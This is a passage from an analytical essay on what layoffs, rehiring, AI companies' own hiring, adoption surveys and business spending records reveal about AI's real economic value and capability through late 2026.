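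A company could therefore blame AI in public, leave the box empty and argue that both answers were honest. Amazon left the box empty, which was consistent with its public account. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told analysts in October 2025 that its cuts were "not even really AI-driven". The real number of jobs lost to AI in large layoffs probably lies between the two counts, which are very far apart. Even Nespresso's 46 jobs may have been lost to another kind of automation, because the box covers any technology.

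Challenger's monthly figures also vary far more than AI's abilities do. Employers blamed AI for about 8,700 cuts from August through October combined, then for 20,992 in November, more than 16 times October's figure, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Much of the jump probably came from Procter & Gamble, which announced in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation.

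Better records may come from California and New York. California will require employers to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs from July 2027 and will publish quarterly totals. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would make firms with more than 50 employees report each year on how AI affects their hiring, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Reports on hiring would be more useful than another checkbox on a layoff notice, because most of AI's effect so far seems to come from jobs that firms never fill.

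### Cutting staff before the AI works

In the Harvard Business Review survey of executives, published in January 2026, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use. Another 39% had made small or moderate cuts in anticipation.

Layoffs made in anticipation of AI show only what managers expect it to do. Suppose a manager dismisses 50 of her 200 staff because she expects AI to do their work next year. She doesn't yet know whether it can, so she would have made the same cut whether the AI later turned out to be excellent or useless. If she had first tested the AI alongside her staff for six months, and would have kept everyone had it failed, the cut would be evidence that it had passed.

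Her expectation might still rest on evidence such as a small trial or a competitor's results, but often it doesn't. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that nine times out of ten, companies preparing AI layoffs have no mature, vetted AI application ready to take over the work.

A company may have good reason to cut jobs before it has proof that AI can do the work. Kristina McElheran, who studied AI in American factories, told Bloomberg that a company sometimes has to do something big and irreversible to show employees and customers that it is changing direction. If she is right, a company that waits for proof might never get the benefit, because it would go on working in the old way. But a company that cuts jobs for this reason still hasn't tested the AI, so outsiders have to wait for its results.

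The share of executives who have cut staff after putting AI to use is probably higher than 2% now, because they answered before AI agents spread through companies during 2026.

### What does rehiring prove?

By the summer of 2026, some companies were bringing people back. The American Bazaar's *Companies reverse AI-driven layoffs as human workers return* (2026) described firms that had found they needed human expertise to keep up quality. Ford said in June that it had recruited or promoted 350 experienced engineers because its AI quality-control tools had fallen short of expectations, as Bussewitz notes. Hiring managers in finance, marketing, law and health care told the staffing firm Robert Half that they had filled jobs similar to those they had cut because of AI.

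Nobody knows how often companies reverse layoffs they blamed on AI. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, and companies that reverse a layoff rarely announce it. International Business Times' *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (2026) reported in November that 52% of American and British workers in a survey had encountered employees returning after AI-related cuts. This percentage could be high even if few employees returned, because if one person comes back to an office of 200, all 200 can say they have encountered it.

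Rehiring can mean that managers overestimated AI, or that the company has more work to do. Suppose 100 support agents handle 100,000 inquiries a year. The company cuts 40 of them, expecting AI to raise each remaining agent's output from 1,000 inquiries to about 1,667. A year later it hires 15 people back, making 75. If there are still 100,000 inquiries, each agent handles 1,333, and the forecast was too optimistic. But if inquiries have grown to 125,000, each agent handles 1,667, as forecast.

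Headlines would describe both cases as failed AI layoffs. But even in the bad case, AI raised output per agent by a third, and the company still needs 25 fewer people than before. To tell the cases apart, an outsider needs to know how much work there was before and after, and whether the new employees do the old jobs, but few companies publish either.

Without those numbers, the company's own explanation counts for more than usual if it admits a mistake, because the admission is embarrassing and growing demand would sound better. Siemiatkowski and Ford both said, in effect, that they had expected too much of AI. Their admissions are better evidence than most layoff announcements, but only about the tools they had tried. Klarna was already recruiting people again in 2025, so its experience shows little about the AI that companies could buy at the end of 2026.

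## Do AI companies' own hiring decisions contradict their claims?

Hiring at companies that make AI should be a clearer test of what AI can do than hiring at Ford or Klarna. Anthropic and OpenAI use their best models before customers can buy them, their managers know where the models fail, and most of their employees are willing to try them. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier study of its own engineers that early access to the best tools put them in a privileged position. If AI can replace engineers anywhere, these two companies should be the first to need fewer engineers.

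Their staffing is hard to interpret for other reasons, though. Both companies are growing so fast that they might need many more people even if each person did several times as much work. Salaries are also a small part of what they spend. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees, which works out to about $2.8 million per employee that quarter. The company would save little by doing without an engineer, and could lose a lot if a project then fell behind a competitor's.

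Anthropic also had a reason to impress investors. Nolan (2026) pointed out that the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, published *When AI builds itself* while it was preparing to go public.

### What the companies claim

Anthropic said in that report that the share of new code written by Claude rose from the low single digits in early 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Its boldest claim about staffing was that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000, which seems at odds with Anthropic's having 3,500 employees itself.

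The same report also gives a reason to keep people. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time. If a share q of researchers' decisions are of the unhelpful kind, Claude does better on

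0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of all decisions, which is more than half only if q is above 68%. Anthropic's researchers are presumably not wrong that often.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that OpenAI has not shown a matching rise in scientific output. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

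OpenAI's November figure, 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided, is an average across kinds of work with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding for inference software, which runs finished models for users.

In these reports, both companies describe AI that does much of the coding and experimenting while people choose the goals and check the results, so a company could believe these claims and still keep hiring.

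### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Anthropic's forecasts go much further. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Late in 2025, an AI safety nonprofit worked out what this would imply along the way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes a published scenario of rapid AI progress, compresses it to 60% of its length, and arrives at these milestones for work inside an AI company:

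| By | Speedup of research engineers | Length of engineering task that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8× | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3× | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5× | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering | No practical limit |

By self-reports, Anthropic was ahead of this schedule in March, when its research staff estimated their gain at about fourfold. Measured results were far behind the schedule. A month after AI should have been completing tasks that take many months, OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff gave them.

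Redwood Research put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. It expected that AI would by then roughly double engineers' speed and usually be able to complete a day's work. The trend it extrapolated for METR's time horizons pointed to 16 hours by the end of 2026, but public models had reached up to 27 hours by November. Progress has therefore been faster than the skeptics' trend but still well short of what Anthropic's forecast seems to require. The forecast has not failed yet, since Redwood Research proposed judging it in July 2027 and Anthropic may have stronger models in-house.

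A company that expects such AI within months can still gain by hiring. Suppose Anthropic hires an experienced engineer at the start of October 2026. Recruiting her costs $100,000 and employing her costs $50,000 a month. After two months of learning the job, she adds $200,000 of value a month. By the end of March she has cost $400,000 and added $800,000, so hiring her pays even if AI can do her whole job on April 1. A junior engineer who needs five months to become useful would have added only $200,000 by then. A company that believed the forecast might therefore keep hiring experienced people and take on few beginners, even if today's AI could not yet do the beginners' work.

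### Headcounts and job openings

Anthropic tripled in size in the year to October 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the company's staffing study. OpenAI planned to grow 78% by the end of 2026, from about 4,500 employees to around 8,000, according to a Financial Times story cited by Futurism. It planned to add jobs in several departments, including product development and sales. Unnamed insiders described the plan, which is weaker evidence than actual hiring.

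Job advertisements give more detail about what the new hires will do. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analyzed the companies' openings in early March. Over the previous year, go-to-market roles (sales and related work) had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research roles made up only 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

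Research's small share of job openings doesn't show that AI has taken over research. If a company has 200 openings, 50 of them in research, the research share is 25%. If it then adds 300 sales openings, the share falls to 10%, though its research hiring hasn't changed. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, so it had about 700 openings in all, roughly 50 of them in research.

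Growth in sales jobs is unremarkable at a young software company that has found customers. The sales roles that help customers use AI, including people who work with a client to fit a model into its business, are more revealing. These roles rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson infer that customers are struggling to make full use of the products. Anthropic and OpenAI are in effect paying engineers to narrow the gap between what AI can do and what customers gain from it. They would need fewer of these engineers if an AI system could learn a customer's business by itself, as a new employee does.

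Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of both companies' postings, which should make these shares easier to follow. Later counts from independent trackers suggest that OpenAI's mix changed little at first. *What frontier AI labs are actually building* found 195 go-to-market roles in May, 29% of the total. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* counted 749 openings in total on August 21.

However, Denain and Hutcheson note that one job posting can lead to ten hires or to none. In FirstIn's records, OpenAI had been advertising for one kind of safety researcher for 3.2 years and one kind of software engineer for 2.9 years. Listings that old look more like standing invitations to apply than jobs that need filling.

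### Fewer beginners in a growing company

The clearest sign of AI in Anthropic's hiring is the shift away from junior technical staff. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the company's staffing study, which found that since early 2025 the junior share had fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. The number of juniors may still have grown. If the technical staff tripled along with the company, Anthropic now has twice as many juniors as before (3 × 14 ÷ 21). If the technical staff only doubled, it has a third more.

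In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explained the preference for experience by saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. An experienced researcher used to need a large team to run experiments, and Claude now does much of that work.

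Anthropic may still be hiring because its agents need people's time. By August, agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. An instant AI would therefore make these sessions only 1.25 times as fast (1/0.8), while people who answered twice as quickly would make them 1.67 times as fast (1/(0.2 + 0.4)). On these figures, Anthropic would gain more from extra human attention than from a faster model.

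It is not clear that the waiting hurts Anthropic much, though. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Idle agents may not be a reason to hire more people, just as nobody hires a person to keep a washing machine running all week.

The evidence on output is more persuasive. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. The tools weren't randomly assigned, so some of the gains could have come from experience or pressure to work faster.

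Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays the Guardian's report that outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, with a stock market listing possibly weeks away. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a company that needs fewer beginners because of Claude is a good advertisement for it. But the study also included findings that a purely promotional document would probably have left out: the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and work outside the company's logged channels had become "invisible, confusing, and discouraged".

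### Revenue per employee

A count of hires mostly measures how fast a company is growing. Suppose two companies each grow from 1,000 to 2,000 employees, while one's revenue rises from $1 billion to $2 billion and the other's from $1 billion to $4 billion. Their hiring pages could look identical, but the second company now takes in twice as much revenue per employee. The effect of size makes hiring at fast-growing companies hard to interpret, and dividing revenue by headcount removes it.

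OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Even if its staff had doubled in that time, revenue per employee would have risen by almost half. At an annual rate of $40 billion, revenue per employee would be $8.9 million with a staff of 4,500 and $5 million with a staff of 8,000. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips AI companies use, had about $5.1 million per employee, according to Epoch AI's figures from its annual filing.

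Estimates like these are rough because AI companies rarely disclose their headcounts. Epoch AI fills the gaps by assuming that staff numbers kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. If the true headcount were 20% higher than assumed, revenue per employee would be 17% lower.

A company can also have a high ratio of revenue to staff without using AI at work. Once a software company has built a product, it can sell it to ten times as many customers without hiring ten times as many people. OpenAI's revenue depends on enormous spending on compute, and its adjusted operating loss in the same quarter was larger than its revenue. The ratio is better evidence than the number of job openings because it at least shows that staff are not growing in step with sales. Showing that AI is the reason requires records of the same people doing the same kind of work, so Anthropic's figures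 per salesperson and per engineer matter more than either company's total revenue.

### Why pay top researchers so much?

Epoch AI roughly estimates that annual pay for researchers ranges from about $50,000 for postdocs at universities to more than $30 million for a few stars at leading companies. If AI were close to replacing researchers, one might expect AI companies to pay them less.

High pay could mean that researchers complement AI, so that more AI and compute make a good researcher more valuable. Suppose a researcher decides how to use $500 million of compute in a year and gets 5% more out of it than the next-best candidate would. She is worth $25 million a year more than that candidate. If she directed only $5 million of compute, the difference would be $250,000. Agents that run experiments cheaply have a similar effect, because they let one person's judgment guide more work. This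 fits Clark's remark about intuition, and it would explain why Anthropic wants senior people and has less use for beginners.

Bidding between companies could produce the same salaries. A company may pay to keep a researcher away from a competitor, or to learn what she knows about how the competitor trains its models. JL (2026) also notes in *The OpenAI Pay Ratchet Effect* that salaries this high rest on the assumption that AI will pay off, and that companies can afford them as long as investors share it. So the salaries suggest that companies consider human judgment scarce and valuable now, but they are weak evidence about how long that will last.

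### What $2,400 a day of AI reveals

Researchers' spending on AI has grown faster than any headcount. The investor Tunguz noted that the median OpenAI researcher used $14 of AI a day in late March 2026 and more than $600 a day by mid-August. OpenAI's November report put the figure at $2,400. Epoch AI had found that usage was doubling roughly every month, and two more doublings from $600 give $2,400.

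Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. JL gives $538,860 as the median pay for AI jobs, so a typical researcher's AI may now cost more at list prices than the researcher does. The comparison is loose because the pay figure comes from a reposted news story, and because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

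The heaviest users cost far more, with one researcher in ten using more than $7,000 a day in August. Tunguz puts this at $2.5 million a year, assuming use every day; on working days alone, it would be $1.75 million. Udinmwen reports that by November top users cost up to $23,000 a day.

OpenAI doesn't pay these prices for its own use. Its list price has to help cover model development, sales and any profit, whereas a researcher's extra use costs the company mainly chips and electricity. If running the models costs 40% of the list price, an illustrative figure, the median researcher's AI use costs OpenAI $240,000 a year instead of $600,000.

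But the same chips could be used for something else. In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power it gave to those experiments fell by 59% in a week. Other experiments took up about 85% of the freed computing power. When freed capacity is reused that quickly, running a researcher's agents has an opportunity cost, the value of whatever the chips would otherwise have done. If paying customers were waiting for capacity, that cost could approach the list price.

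Either way, the spending implies a lower limit on how much OpenAI thinks its agents help. Let W be the value of a researcher's yearly work without AI, u the uplift and C the yearly cost of the AI. The AI is worth paying for if

(u − 1) × W > C.

If a researcher's work is worth $1 million, u has to be above 1.24 to justify spending $240,000 on AI and above 1.6 to justify spending $600,000. If the work is worth $5 million, 1.05 and 1.12 are enough, respectively. A company with very valuable researchers can therefore reasonably spend a lot on AI for a modest uplift.

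Individual researchers also don't pay the bill, so they have little reason to stop when another agent costs more than it contributes. OpenAI could limit their usage but has let it keep doubling, which suggests that the company expects to gain from it. Meanwhile, OpenAI has planned to hire thousands more people, which would make sense if agents made its staff more valuable. But a company with plenty of investors' money might do the same simply because it doesn't have to choose between agents and staff.

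### Does the hiring refute the claims?

*Anthropic's SWE Hiring Up 188%* argues that Anthropic's hiring contradicts its claims. According to the job tracker GrepJob, the company's open software engineering positions rose by 188% while its leaders were predicting the end of programming as a profession. The article advises developers to ignore the predictions and watch the hiring pages.

Engineering openings rose 188%, to 2.9 times their earlier number, and the whole company tripled in the year to October 2026. The two periods may not match, but engineering openings seem to have grown roughly in line with the company. If engineers were becoming either unnecessary or more important than other staff, one would expect the two growth rates to differ.

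The argument from hiring is strongest against the most extreme predictions. In November 2025 the Anthropic engineer Adam Wolff said that software engineering might be "done" as soon as the first half of 2026. By June, Anthropic was describing human code review as a new bottleneck, and it kept hiring technical staff. In January 2026 Amodei said that models might do most or all of software engineers' work within six to twelve months. The twelve-month deadline is a month away, and the hiring is good evidence that models will not meet it.

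Amodei's best-known prediction, from March 2025, was that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research judged in late 2025 that this had not happened. Anthropic's own stricter count was still only a little above 80% in May 2026, although its leaders say the share is 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Hiring is not evidence for or against this prediction, because AI can write nearly all the code while companies still need engineers. Redwood Research notes that employees estimated a speedup of only 20% to 40% when Claude was probably already writing most of Anthropic's code.

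The rival explanation is that Anthropic is growing fast and still needs people for the steps that AI doesn't speed up. This explanation can fit any headcount, because headcount alone doesn't show how much AI raises productivity. Tripling the staff would mean six times as much work if output per person doubled and twelve times as much if it quadrupled, and outsiders can't measure the amount of work.

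The mix of hires is a better test of the explanation, because it could have contradicted it. If Claude were doing little of the routine coding, Anthropic would have had less reason to cut the junior share of its technical hires by two-thirds while growing so quickly. Anthropic may also have cut that share because, at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, it can attract experienced people more easily than when it was small, or because it expects powerful AI soon and may not want to spend months training beginners. But some of its managers said they were hiring fewer people because of AI, and output per person rose as the tools spread.

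AI companies' hiring is evidence against forecasts that software engineers would be unnecessary by now, but it is consistent with the companies' reports of what their AI already does. Those reports would be much less believable if Anthropic went back to filling a quarter of its technical jobs with beginners while still saying that Claude did most of the coding.

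## What do adoption surveys and purchase records show?

Anthropic and OpenAI use their own AI at cost. Other organizations have to pay for it and can decide not to, so their choices are closer to the textbook case of revealed preference. Economists track those choices by surveying firms about whether they use AI and looking at what they pay for it. The surveys seem to disagree widely. Around the end of 2025, one American survey found that 18% of firms used AI, and another found 78%.

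### Why one survey finds 18% and another 78%

The lower figure comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. The higher figure comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's monthly survey of senior executives. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the two figures and looks for reasons they differ.

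The Census and Atlanta Fed figures differ partly because they weight firms differently. The Census counts every firm once, and 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. The Atlanta Fed weights firms by their number of employees, so its figure is roughly the share of workers whose employer uses AI. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers. If 17% of the smaller firms and 80% of the larger ones used AI, just under 18% of firms would use it, but 52% of workers would work for a firm that did.

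The effect is smaller in the real data. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) applied both weightings to answers from the same Census survey and got 18% and 32%. Weighting therefore explains about 14 points of the 60-point gap between the surveys.

Large firms are also more likely to count as AI users. If each employee has a 5% chance of using AI at work, a firm of ten has a 40% chance of employing at least one user (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while a firm of 250 is almost certain to, even though the expected share of employees using AI is the same in both.

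The wording of the question matters at least as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, contrasts a business whose workers need AI to make what customers pay for with one that has only automated its customer service. The old question was aimed at the first kind. The share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% by September 2025. The Census Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and by the end of the year the share was 18%.

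Much of that jump must come from the wording, because it was proportionally largest where AI is least involved in making the product. Reported use rose from about 5% to about 12% among manufacturers, and from about 23% to 33% among professional services firms, such as law and accounting practices. A factory that uses a chatbot for emails isn't using it to make its goods, but a law firm often sells the text that a chatbot helps write.

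The Atlanta Fed's question is broader still. It counts a firm as an AI user if an executive ticks any item on a list that includes text generation, image creation, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Only 54% (again weighted by staff) ticked large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. The other 24 percentage points come from firms that use only other kinds of AI, some of which existed long before chatbots.

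Survey results also depend on who answers. About one in ten Census respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI. Executives should know more, but Allen points out that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report that they use it. Employees' answers fall in between. In November 2025, 41% said they used generative AI for work, and 12% said they had used it every day in the previous week.

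Other counts extend the range further:

| Source and period | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 | Firms that used AI in any business function | 17–20% |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, weighted by employees | 32% |
| Survey of individuals, November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Ramp, October 2026 | Ramp's business customers that paid for AI | 56.8% |
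| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | Firms using any kind of AI, weighted by employees | 78% |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | Respondents whose organization regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) warns against averaging adoption figures from surveys and purchase records or reading them as a trend. A firm may use a free tool and leave no payment record, or pay for subscriptions that its staff rarely use. Each figure is probably about right for what it measures, but none measures how much a firm uses AI or what it gains from it.

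Data on tasks come closer to measuring how much firms use AI. The Anthropic study mentioned earlier, by Massenkoff and McCrory, rated 94% of computing and mathematical tasks as suitable for AI and found meaningful use in 33%. It measured use from what people bring to Claude, so it leaves out work done with other companies' AI. The 94% may also be too high, since a task that looks easy for AI on paper can prove hard in a real office. Some of the gap is probably unused capability, but the two percentages aren't enough to work out how much. Still, the gap shows why a firm that counts as an adopter may use AI for only a small part of what it could.

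### What executives have seen and what they expect

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their firms. More than 90% said it had not affected employment over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and to cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected the largest productivity gain, about 2.25%.

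The executives in the American and British panels regularly forecast their own firms' sales and employment, and the forecasts closely match what happens a year later. They can check a sales forecast against the accounts, but their estimates of AI's effect are as hard to check as the ones that METR's developers got wrong. If a firm's sales per employee move by several percent a year for other reasons, a 1% gain from AI could easily go unnoticed.

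The averages are also less informative than they look, because of how the survey recorded the answers. Executives chose among five categories, and the highest was a gain of more than 5%. Yotzov and colleagues counted every answer in that category as 7.5% and every smaller gain as 2.5%. In all, 12% of firms expected a large gain and 25% a small one, which gives

0.12 × 7.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 ≈ 1.5%,

or about 1.4% after subtracting the few that expected a loss. If the firms in the top category had really expected gains of 30%, the true average would have been about 4%, and the survey would still have produced 1.4%. It is good evidence that most executives expect little from AI, but poor evidence of how much the enthusiastic minority expects.

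Expectations were also rising. British firms had answered the same questions in early 2025, and within a year their expected productivity gain rose from 1.5% to 1.9% and their expected job losses from 0.8% to 1.4%. Those that expected to shrink said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, and payroll studies have since found the same pattern. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found that AI had already raised productivity, by amounts that varied across sectors. This is consistent with the larger survey, which found an average past gain of 0.29%.

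Most of these answers date from the winter of 2025–26. Executives who saw no effect by then had mainly seen chatbots. The surveyed executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week.

### What firms pay

Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives in March 2026 for *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*. The executives reported that their firms had spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $2,068 in 2026. Across all private employers, the planned 2026 spending would come to about $280 billion. These figures include hardware, training and IT support as well as software, so AI companies receive only part of the total.

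Hardly any firms planned to spend close to the average amount per employee in 2026. More than half planned to spend $200 or less, while the top tenth planned at least $2,800. The average would be higher, at $3,108, if the most extreme 1% of answers were not capped at the level just below them. Firms in professional and business services planned to spend $3,470 per employee, and manufacturers nearly $900.

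Payment records give a similar picture of the typical firm. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* used card and bill payments from more than 70,000 American businesses. The median firm spent $11.38 per employee a month on AI, the top 10% spent $611, and the top 1% spent about $7,450. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that these figures had risen to $16.32, $801 and $10,200 by October 2026.

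A median of $16.32 a month is $196 a year, just under the $200 that more than half the executives had set as their upper limit. The survey and the payment records cover different firms and use different definitions, so their agreement makes the figure for a typical firm fairly believable. The sources differ much more on heavy users. Ramp's top 10% spend about $9,600 a year, probably because its customers include many technology startups.

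According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from firms, and these are largely venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. Within firms, engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer support's share is growing fastest, from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, which fits the evidence from layoffs that AI most plausibly replaces people in support.

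The records also show when people use AI. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. (A token is a word or piece of a word, and AI companies charge by the token.) Sunday's share would be 14.3% if use were spread evenly over the week, and its share of ordinary card payments is 6.5%. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours.

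That conclusion is probably right, but a falling Sunday share doesn't mean unsupervised use is falling. If total use tripled over those months from 100 units to 300, Sunday's use nearly doubled, from 9.8 units to 18.9. An agent that answers customers without supervision would also be busiest when customers are at work.

### How much value does a purchase imply?

A rational, informed firm doesn't pay more for AI than it expects the AI to be worth, so its spending is a lower limit on the value it expects. If an employee's output is worth about what she costs, the firm must expect AI to raise her output by a fraction of at least the yearly cost of her AI divided by the yearly cost of employing her. The same calculation gave the lower limit for OpenAI's researchers.

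For a worker who costs $100,000 a year, the planned $2,068 needs a gain of about 2%. That is roughly 40 hours in a working year of 2,000 hours, or under ten minutes a day. The same calculation for other buyers gives very different floors:

| Buyer | AI spending per employee a year | Gain needed on a $100,000 worker |
|---|---|---|
| Median Ramp customer, October 2026 | $196 | 0.2% |
| Average firm, plans for 2026 | $2,068 | 2.1% |
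| Ramp's top 10%, October 2026 | $9,612 | 9.6% |
| Ramp's top 1%, October 2026 | $122,400 | 122% |

The typical firm's spending shows almost nothing about what AI can do, because four hours saved in a year would pay for it. But the top 1% of firms by spending would need much larger gains, even though many of their employees are engineers who cost more than $100,000. ERE, a trade publication for recruiters, puts the average cost of an American software engineer at $16,000 a month. At that cost, AI at $10,200 a month would have to raise an engineer's output by 64% to pay for itself. These firms either expect very large gains or are not buying on the basis of expected gains.

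The survey answers suggest that some firms expect much more than the published averages. If the 2.25% gain that American executives expect builds up evenly over three years, it averages about 1.1%, or $1,100 a year on a $100,000 worker. Firms planned to spend almost twice that in 2026. They may expect most of the benefit later, or they may value things that sales per employee doesn't capture. But the mismatch could also arise if the heaviest spenders expect gains far above the survey's 7.5% limit, because their large budgets would raise average spending while their answers would barely raise the average forecast.

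What buyers spend on AI is a minimum estimate of its value to them, and the true value can be much higher. A lawyer who would pay $500 a month for an AI subscription pays $20 if that is the price, the same as someone who would pay at most $21. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States is $172 billion a year. This is the amount users would have been willing to pay beyond what they did pay, and most of the tools are free or nearly so. The estimate covers consumers, but firms that pay ordinary subscription prices could be getting a similar bargain. Low spending is therefore poor evidence that AI is worth little.

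### What happens when the price falls

The price of AI is falling quickly, so spending on it can fall even as use grows. If the price drops tenfold and a firm uses five times as much, its bill halves. For the firm in the table, spending would fall from $2,068 to $1,034 per employee, and the gain needed to cover the cost would fall from 2.1% to 1%. Anyone who measured usefulness by spending would conclude that AI had become half as useful, even though the firm's staff were using it for far more of their work. Spending rises after a tenfold price cut only if use grows more than tenfold, which requires a price elasticity of demand above 1.

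Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the effective price of a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. In August, spending per employee at the top 1% of firms fell 9.7%. Fortune (2026) quoted Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, calling the change a "crack in the AI thesis", because AI companies had counted on cheaper tokens to greatly increase demand for their best models.

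The August drop now looks less serious. Kharazian had mentioned that engineers take holidays in August, and by October the same group was spending well above its July level. But falling prices still affected spending. In October the price per token fell another 21%, while total AI spending rose 1.65%. If all of that spending had gone to tokens, firms would have used about 29% more of them than in September (1.0165/0.79).

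The price Ramp tracks is an average over everything its customers buy, so it also falls when firms switch to cheaper models. Some firms have set company-wide defaults that steer employees away from the most advanced, or frontier, models. Frontier models still accounted for about 68% of spending in September, and for about 45% of tokens at the start of the month. If the two figures cover roughly the same purchases, a frontier token cost on average about two and a half times as much as a token from other models.

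That premium is better evidence of capability than total spending is. A firm might buy AI because it is fashionable, but a firm that pays two and a half times as much for a supplier's better model instead of its cheaper one presumably thinks the difference matters for at least some of its work. The company-wide defaults are evidence that the difference doesn't matter for much of the rest.

### What AI companies earn

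AI companies' revenue is the sum of these purchases and what consumers pay. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Their combined revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, and You and Bye call the further acceleration astonishing for companies of this size. Some forecasters use these figures to predict when AI will automate its own development.

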